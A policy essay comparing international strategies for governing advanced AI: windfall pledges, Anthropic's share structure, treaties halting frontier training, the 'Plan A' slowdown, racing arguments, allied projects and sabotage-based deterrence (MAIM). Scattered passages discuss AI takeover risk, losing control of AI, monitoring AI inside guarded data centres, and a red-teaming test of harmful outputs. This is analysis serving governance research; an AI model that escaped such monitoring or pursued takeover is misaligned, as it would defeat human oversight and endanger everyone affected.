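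Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculated how such a pledge would affect safety in a race. In their model, the winner's safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster, and it depends on how far ahead the winner is and how much the companies dislike losing to each other:

Safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity is how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (just as bad). With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is only 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A pledge lowers the enmity that matters for the companies' decisions:

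Effective enmity = enmity × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pd)

Here p is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d is how bad the donation seems to the companies compared with a disaster. If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. With the same d, a pledge of about 65 per cent would remove the risk altogether. The winner would also be better off. It would keep only about 35 per cent of the prize, but because it values each donated dollar at 80 cents, it would value a safe win at about 87 per cent of the full prize. Without the pledge, it would have only a 40 per cent chance of getting anything.

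Bova and colleagues find that companies generally gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. To stop anyone benefiting without signing, they suggest a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, though any one company could then block it. They also assume that the winner will pay. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or refuse to pay, and a company with superintelligence might be too powerful for a court to compel.

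A developer might also avoid donating without breaking any rule. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss, and it has committed to spending about $900 billion. A company that kept putting its revenue into chips could reach superintelligence before it had any windfall profit to share.

### Benefits for countries without shares

Governments could tax windfall profits instead, but most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is based. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that this country is not the only one with a legitimate claim, because the profits may also depend on workers, data, energy and research elsewhere. Two possible remedies are an international fund and formulary allocation, in which governments divide a company's taxable profit among countries by an agreed formula, such as one based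 on its sales in each. O'Keefe and colleagues think their clause has an advantage over a tax because it could send money abroad and needs the consent of companies rather than political majorities.

Other schemes share AI itself. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources to develop AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, and money. Chips and data would give a country the most independence, but could also create another competitor. Access is easier to control, so the provider can threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues therefore count coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing, and suggest starting with low-risk projects such as digital infrastructure in poorer countries.

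Benefits can also be a reward for accepting safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international body that would certify countries that meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, almost every other country would have a strong reason to follow. But the scheme offers much less to those two countries, which already have advanced AI.

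### Who owns Anthropic, and who controls it

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how widely ownership of an AI developer can be spread at present. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about 7.4 per cent of its stock. Bercea reports public offerings in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of the European Economic Area. Small investors got less than a fifth of the shares sold, or under 1.5 per cent of the company.

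Foreign states had already invested in Anthropic: Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion funding round in February, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took part, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong* reports that several banks, partly because of American rules on the arms trade, refused IPO orders from mainland China and Hong Kong or doubted that these buyers would receive any shares. The prospectus did not state this restriction, according to Nayar's *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook*.

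The exclusion may not last, because investors from both places could buy SpaceX shares once trading began, but they still could not use what they partly owned. Deccan Chronicle's *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-Owned Entities* describes a 2025 rule under which Anthropic refuses service to any organisation majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it operates.

Votes are even less widely spread than shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out five classes of stock:

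| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9 per cent in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Generally none |
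| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On a few matters only |

An investor who bought the entire offering for $81 billion would have only 6 or 7 per cent of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that issuing more shares would not dilute the founders' vote, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent. The Class F share starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, and other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can end the arrangement.

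This structure might improve safety, since the founders and the trust can put caution ahead of profit even if shareholders want faster development. It does little to reassure a rival state, though. Bostrom would use votes to reward countries that accept common rules, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders.

However, the founders have made a personal version of the windfall promise by pledging 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That equity is worth very roughly $110 billion at the offer price, whereas Anthropic would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. The pledge covers only the founders' own wealth and gives no foreign government a claim on the company.

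### When a government wants control

In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also blacklisted the company. On 27 August a judge ordered the department to reverse the blacklisting, which the judge called illegal retaliation for criticism, The Information (2026) reports. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel supply chain risk designation made under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but after more than half a year the dispute was still unresolved.

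Bostrom expects politicians and wealthy investors who own shares to resist a government seizure of AI companies. That seems plausible while the companies are merely very profitable. If officials believed one company was weeks from a decisive strategic advantage, they would have a much stronger reason to take it over, and foreign shareholders could do little except sue.

Bostrom recognises that ordinary regulation could not keep up with a fast takeoff. He suggests a much closer link between company and government, perhaps with officials working inside the company or regular meetings with the president. This would improve oversight, but the company would start to resemble the national project that foreign investors feared.

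Over a ten-year takeoff, shareholders could collect dividends, vote at ten annual meetings and see whether governments respected their rights. A ten-week takeoff could be over before the next annual meeting or any windfall donation. Share prices would respond within minutes. A foreign government could therefore sell its shares at a large profit while the exchange stayed open, but the money would not protect it from a rival that controlled superintelligence.

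## Stop first, build together later

Merging projects, agreeing on a pace or spreading ownership would take months or years, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Supporters of a halt want rivals to stop, or slow down sharply, before trying to build anything together. They doubt that governments could negotiate terms, find the world's chips and train inspectors during a takeoff that might last only weeks.

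Christiano (2026) takes a mild version of this view in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects AI to make AI research much faster within a year or two. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down much more sharply later. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%.

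### A treaty to halt development

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, with the United States and China as the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement.

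| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running today's models | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |
| Training run below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Complete ban |
| Cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Monitored sites only |
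| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would help people evade inspection | Complete ban |

The ban on large training runs starts at the same level that MAGIC would set for everyone outside its single laboratory, but it has no exemptions. The limit would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

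Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone could own a cluster this size without inspection, but using it to break the treaty would be slow.

Intelligence agencies and police would first track down existing chips, and inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the large data centres. The United States and China could each also make their own checks. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

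Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members would respond to violators first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The draft includes a dispute process to avoid unnecessary use of these powers. A council of two states would be in command rather than a single state, but a small country might not see much difference.

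The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after certain conditions were met, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest a globally monitored development project should exist by then. A joint project would therefore come at the end of the halt, whereas Brundage and MacAskill put the merger first, hoping it would give the partners enough of a lead to pause.

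They also reject racing to AGI and then pausing while it solves alignment, because early AGI might not be able to solve the problem and a more capable system might be too dangerous to trust with it. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer if five years is not enough.

### Deciding when to start again

A halt achieves little if it ends too early, but a permanent one gives up most of what AI could offer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

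Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a limit to the computing power used in training. Each possible condition for raising that limit gets a rating on four points:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it
- sovereignty, or how free members remain to change their minds
- precedent in earlier treaties

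Accuracy matters most in Finke's ranking, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
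| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members will specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A joint project would be easy to verify because everyone could see whether it existed. It would free the partners from competing, so they could spend more on safety, but it would not by itself make AI safe. Finke also expects governments to hesitate to create something that could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

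Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the limit, but it is hard to define. In one test Finke cites, people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people found one within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition, members would have raised the limit too soon.

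Finke therefore recommends leaving the condition until later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose terms for raising the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave after extraordinary events; Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The member would have to give four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre so far took to build.

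A treaty that lapses unless it is extended prevents a permanent deadlock, but it favours whoever is most eager to restart. A country that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits would stay until members agreed that the danger had passed, so the most cautious country would have the advantage.

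### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a short halt combined with a long period of slow development. Its six authors, including Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call this course Plan A. They wrote it as a year-by-year story but present it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade report, they stop developing new models but keep running existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. Companies then gradually build AI up to the level of top human experts. From 2035 to 2039 the consortium holds AI at that level while researchers work on alignment, and from 2040 it allows a cautious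 move to superintelligence.

Under Plan A, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba do the training throughout, in data centres that both governments can inspect. The two countries raise the ceiling together. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. For most of its eleven years, the plan is therefore closer to a pacing agreement than a full halt.

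The economy would still change quickly during the slowdown. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor who speaks only for himself, points out that unequal growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan would therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

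The deal leaves many safety rules for later. Once everyone can see the research, governments bargain over which training methods to ban, and stronger countries have more influence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this makes the deal little more than a way to use force with good information. Leaving the rules for later would at least make the deal easier to sign, because the two governments would not have to settle every technical dispute in advance. But they would have to settle those disputes later, when the models were more capable and more valuable.

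### Inspectors or a laboratory

People who want to stop first also disagree with supporters of a joint laboratory about which institution to create. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. It describes a new public laboratory as politically realistic but says the laboratory would spend its time catching up with the leading companies. The post supports a pause combined with a merger of those companies, which it says would improve safety, but it considers their chief executives too egotistical to agree.

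The post therefore recommends a treaty setting limits that no developer may cross ("red lines"), followed by an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It claims that nuclear governance developed in this order, but the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty did greatly expand the agency's inspections. Governments could equally well start an AI agency first and let it gain experience while they negotiated the red lines.

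Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes creating both an IAEA for AI and a CERN for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises his proposal, under which only countries that accept verifiable rules on computing could import large numbers of chips, and the CERN for AI would centralise the training of frontier models. The agency could keep outsiders from racing the laboratory, and access to the laboratory's work could give countries a reason to accept inspection. The agency is still more urgent, because it could inspect separate companies before anyone had agreed to merge them.

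Inspection alone may not stop a determined government. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that Iran's nuclear programme shows why such an agency could not prevent every crisis. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The inspectors had done their job, but they could not make Iran comply or stop Israel from attacking. Lawfare draws similar lessons from the agency that monitors chemical weapons, which had difficulties in Syria and Russia.

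A more ambitious design would let members stop dangerous computing themselves. As Finke describes it, they would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member could halt development by withholding its key. Such data centres would be multi-sovereign, with several states controlling the same machines. Bostrom's coded signals for data centres are similar, but no single government could shut the machines down by stopping its own signal.

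Giving every member a veto protects the weakest one, but it makes shutdowns more likely. If ten members each had a 2 per cent chance every year of withholding their key over an unrelated quarrel, computing would stop in almost one year out of five. Requiring two members to withhold their keys would reduce the annual risk to under 2 per cent, but a country without allies could no longer protect itself. Limiting the keys to large training runs would be a better compromise, because hospitals and banks could keep using existing models during a dispute.

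The AI Futures Project relies on a cruder threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" after the nuclear doctrine. Destroying a data centre could start a war, so keys would be much safer if engineers could make them work. Finke does not count on having keys, and assumes that the main deterrent would be the damage to a violator's reputation.

### A faster takeoff needs an earlier halt

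Suppose negotiations take one year, and building the equipment to check compliance takes another two. In a ten-year takeoff, governments could do both after takeoff began and have seven years left, but in a ten-week takeoff, they would have to do all three years' work beforehand. The only way to be sure of having those three years is to stop while AI is still too weak to start the takeoff.

Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before AI can automate AI research. After that point, limits on training would not be enough, because existing models could find better algorithms that made up for the missing computing power. Inspectors would also have to control what people used those models for. They add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so waiting for a clear warning could mean stopping too late.

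Plan A takes a bigger risk, because it would let companies build AI as capable as the best human experts and then hold it at that level for about five years. *Introducing Plan A* argues that people could keep such systems inside guarded data centres, monitor everything they did and put them to work on alignment. If takeoff from that level took years, the other members would have time to respond to a violation, but if it took days, a single violation during those five years could produce far more capable AI before they could respond.

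The 2029 starting date also looks late if Christiano is right that AI research could accelerate within a year or two. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so the governments would have to begin with something simpler. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 suggests checking only that chips are running existing models and not training new ones.

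If takeoff turns out to be slow, an early halt would deprive people of years of medical and economic progress to prevent something they could have handled as it developed. They would also live longer with dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### A sudden restart

Algorithms could keep improving during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which an uninspected cluster of 16 H100 chips could perform in three days. A single advance can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary improvement.

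These gains could make progress after the restart more abrupt than it was during the race. Suppose algorithms improve at this rate during a five-year halt, and the first training run afterward uses ten times as much computing as the last one before it. The new run would be 2,430 times as effective. Before the halt, the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, or about thirteenfold once better algorithms are included, so a single model would bring about three years of progress at the earlier pace.

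Scher and colleagues would prevent this by banning the research. If the ban worked perfectly, only the tenfold increase in computing would remain, which is less than a year's progress. They dislike restricting science but see no alternative. The ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

Finke would instead raise the limit gradually. In the same example, members could set the first limit 243 times below the size of the last run before the halt, so that the first new model was about as capable as the old ones. They could then raise the limit tenfold at a time and test the results at each step. They would need four steps to reach the size of run that would otherwise have come all at once. This works only if members know how far algorithms have advanced. Plan A's rule that all research must be public would help them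 find out and keep any company from restarting with a secret breakthrough. But it would also give every new idea to anyone running a hidden project.

### A halt that lasts too long

The members might never agree to resume. A country that was behind would have little reason to end a halt that kept its rival from pulling further ahead, and companies that had adapted to the limits might lobby to keep them. Finke's five-year term is one answer. *Introducing Plan A* also proposes raising the ceiling as fast as safety allows, so that members get enough out of the deal to stay in it. Its author doubts that any agreement would survive fifty years of inaction. START and its successor lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

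Some supporters would accept a permanent halt. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, never agreeing on when to build it is better than building it too soon. Governments that put the risk at only around 10 per cent may disagree, especially if their citizens are dying of diseases that AI might cure.

Secret projects gain most from a complete halt. If everyone else stops, even a small hidden project will eventually take the lead. A slowly rising ceiling makes this harder, because the project has to overtake companies that are still advancing with far more chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert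 projects and remains substantially uncertain.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could fail in this way. They considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, so that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option so that people could keep using today's AI, and accepted a shorter breakout time. If leaders later suspected that a rival had a secret project, they would have to weigh the danger that it would succeed against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

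## The case for keeping a lead and not binding oneself to rivals

A government that signs a halt, a pact or a merger treaty has to trust its rivals for years. Opponents of such agreements think the front-runner should keep its lead and set its own pace. Some would cooperate with nobody, some would cooperate only with allies, and some would use threats to hold rivals back.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

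In September 2026, the US government took the firmest position against binding itself to rivals. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead. He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). CBS News quotes him as telling reporters after Xi's visit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies.

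Treasury Secretary Bessent said of the AI race on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that America's huge defence budget would then be no protection (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead. Its head, Jay Clayton, said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

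These officials left most of the reasoning unstated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it before criticizing it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The argument assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety would then depend on who had that control, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, the front-runner should be very reluctant to make concessions, because it can refuse a deal today and sign one next year, but it cannot regain its lead once it has shared its methods or let a rival catch up.

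Supporters of racing can also argue that it helps safety research, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have it to study and can use it to help with the research. On this view, a slowdown would delay progress on safety as well as the arrival of dangerous systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a score to show why racing looks rational. Only the order of the numbers matters.

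| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives the better score whatever the rival does, though both countries would prefer holding back together, for 3 each, to racing each other, for 2 each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these scores leave out the damage racing could do to the winner. A hurried winner might lose control of its AI, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop it. Suppose these risks take 2 points off every outcome in which anyone races. If the rival holds back, racing now scores 2, which is worse than the 3 for also holding back. If the rival races, racing scores 0 and holding back scores −2, so racing is still better.

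On these numbers, racing makes sense only against a rival that will probably race anyway. Much of the argument therefore depends on Bessent's claim that China won't pause, which Washington has not tested by offering a mutual pause. Trump also doubts that there is much danger to avoid. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

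The case for racing is strongest if takeoff is fast, because the front-runner could then win before anyone else could respond. In a slow takeoff, there may be no point at which one developer wins outright. If a rival that reaches the same capabilities a few months later can still defend itself, the front-runner gives up much less by slowing down.

### Spending a lead on safety

A lead can also give a project time to be cautious. Brundage makes this argument for a joint project, and Belfield (2024) makes it for an alliance led by the United States in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But a project can stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the delay caused by its caution.

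Most estimates of the American lead are shorter than the year or more that Trump claims. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports assessments from the first half of 2026 that put Chinese open models three to six months behind, while the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. The security specialist Carlos Perez, whom the article quotes, warns that China has models it has not made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

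Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and stops for three months to make its newest model safe. A Chinese follower that keeps its usual pace will cut the lead to three months. If the follower steals the model's weights on the first day of the pause, it can run the model at once, but it may lack the training methods, experienced staff and enough chips to build on it quickly. The theft may save it less than the full six months.

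| Time the theft saves the follower | Lead just after the theft | Position after the three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None (no theft) | 6 months | Developer 3 months ahead |
| 2 months | 4 months | Developer 1 month ahead |
| 4 months | 2 months | Follower 1 month ahead |
| 6 months | None | Follower 3 months ahead |

If the theft saves four months, the developer can pause for less than two months without losing its lead. If the follower instead stole the same weights on the last day of the pause, it could at most catch up, because the developer would have built nothing better since the pause began. A developer that plans to pause should therefore secure its weights first.

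Theft does the most damage in a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasted three months, a developer with a six-month lead could take its three-month pause and still finish just as the follower was starting. If theft gained the follower four months, the follower would start a month before the developer and probably finish first. In a ten-year takeoff, the same theft would also put the follower a month ahead, but the developer would have years to recover.

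Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth level. Reaching those levels would require intrusive vetting and windowless, sealed-off offices, which would slow research and shorten the lead.

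A follower can also narrow the gap by collecting a model's answers, without taking its weights. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September 2026 American security agencies said Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The answers are less useful to a follower than the weights would be, but collecting them is much harder to prevent while the model is on sale.

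Trump's estimate that American developers have a one-year lead is a good argument for slowing down, since they could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead. But the administration wants to preserve the lead, and the lead gives developers extra time for safety work only if they are willing to give some of it up.

### A coalition of democracies

Allies could lengthen the lead by pooling what they have and keeping it from everyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to do this. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, though whether a shorter lead would be decisive is much disputed.

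Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits, defend each other and cooperate on job losses. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression but would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants the coalition to attract new members by steadily increasing the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of staying out, until ideally the whole world has joined. In September he added talks with China, so he evidently sees the coalition partly as a position to bargain from.

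Mint's *Trump's no ‘guardrails’ to Xi ‘human control’* reports that Pax Silica, a US-led group, already works to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, and that India joined it in February 2026. But attracting members takes years. Depriving a rival of chips also takes years, because the chips it already has keep working. If takeoff lasted ten weeks, the coalition would have only the members and the lead it started with.

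Belfield proposes that the US government lead a partnership to build frontier AI with allied countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. He ranks three kinds of Western project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven tests.

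| Test | Private company | US government alone | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair and share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the AI | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests AI rigorously before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse: its owners cannot easily abuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
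| Feasible: it could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five tests and last on feasibility, but a ranking does not show how big the differences are. The other benefits also depend on feasibility, since a project that never starts provides neither safety nor legitimacy. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot that buys the next generation of chips and carries out one frontier training run. If it went well, the partners would scale it up, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. He expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, which makes the plan a poor fit for a fast takeoff that starts soon.

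Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to agree to it. The partners would also have to write risk assessments for each other, and could show China edited versions. This might reassure China, but the partnership would have a longer lead than the United States alone, so China would have more to fear if the reassurances turned out to be false.

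### Rivals inside the alliance

A decisive strategic advantage would let its holder dominate friends as well as enemies. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Belfield points out that the United States then kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. An American victory in AI could leave allies in the same position.

Belfield's partnership gives US allies only limited protection. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, whereas MacAskill's plan would at least give them votes. Their main protection would be the ability to leave, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. They could also threaten to build a rival project, and in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. But Belfield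 doubts the threat would be very credible, since the East Asian allies rely on American military protection.

Partners can use a threat to leave only while the project needs them. In a ten-year takeoff, the project would have to replace its chips several times, so chip suppliers would keep their influence, but in a ten-week takeoff it could finish with the chips it already had. Allies who expect a fast takeoff should therefore insist on their safeguards before they contribute anything.

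Competition could also continue inside the alliance. Amodei's coalition would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as separate companies, and its free trade in chips might help new competitors in other member countries. Suppose a company is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company. If it pauses for three months, it will still be three months ahead of China but two months behind the other American company. A country can use its lead to work on safety only if the companies that share the lead agree to slow down together. In his September plan, Amodei asks them to do that, while Belfield's partnership would end the competition only once it had absorbed the other projects.

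### Sabotage in place of treaties

Belfield thinks a rival with no hope of winning the race can submit to the winner, negotiate with it or threaten it. If nothing else matters after losing, as Bessent argues, a government about to lose will accept great risks to prevent it, so Beijing has a reason to choose threats. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, as saying, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance."

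Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a whole strategy on this danger. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait quietly for the result. They think that the threat of sabotage already restrains such projects, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation restrained the superpowers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is meant to work as follows:

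1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. A rival's spies find out what the project is doing.
3. The rival's government concludes that it is in danger either way. The project may lose control of its AI, or it may keep control and use the AI to dominate others.
4. The rival sabotages the project, starting with the methods least likely to cause a war.
5. The first state expects all this, so it does not start the project, or lets the rival inspect it.

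The sabotage can escalate. After spying, a government might steal model weights, bribe or blackmail insiders, or quietly spoil training runs. It could then launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that bomb the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. No treaty is necessary, because each government only has to believe that the others would act.

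That belief is justified only if governments can see one another's projects. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They suggest using AI inspectors to check what the chips inside are doing. The inspectors would examine the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing any secrets.

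Governments must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, for example 10,000 copies of a system that each work at 100 times human speed. They want states to spell out in advance how they would respond, and to leave ordinary AI services alone. But companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so a developer that automated a little more every month might never take a single step that seemed to justify a war.

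Sabotage has to deter a rival without starting a war. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a government can spoil one without leaving clear evidence. But if the victim blames a software fault, it won't be deterred and will probably try again. The victim therefore has to suspect sabotage, though avoiding war may depend on its being unable to prove it.

Good security creates another conflict. A developer that protects its weights from Chinese spies also keeps out Chinese saboteurs, which may leave Beijing with no way to stop the project except a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend security that would stop well-financed terrorists but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A front-runner that wants to use its lead to work on safety needs much stronger protection than that, so it would be hard to follow both strategies at once.

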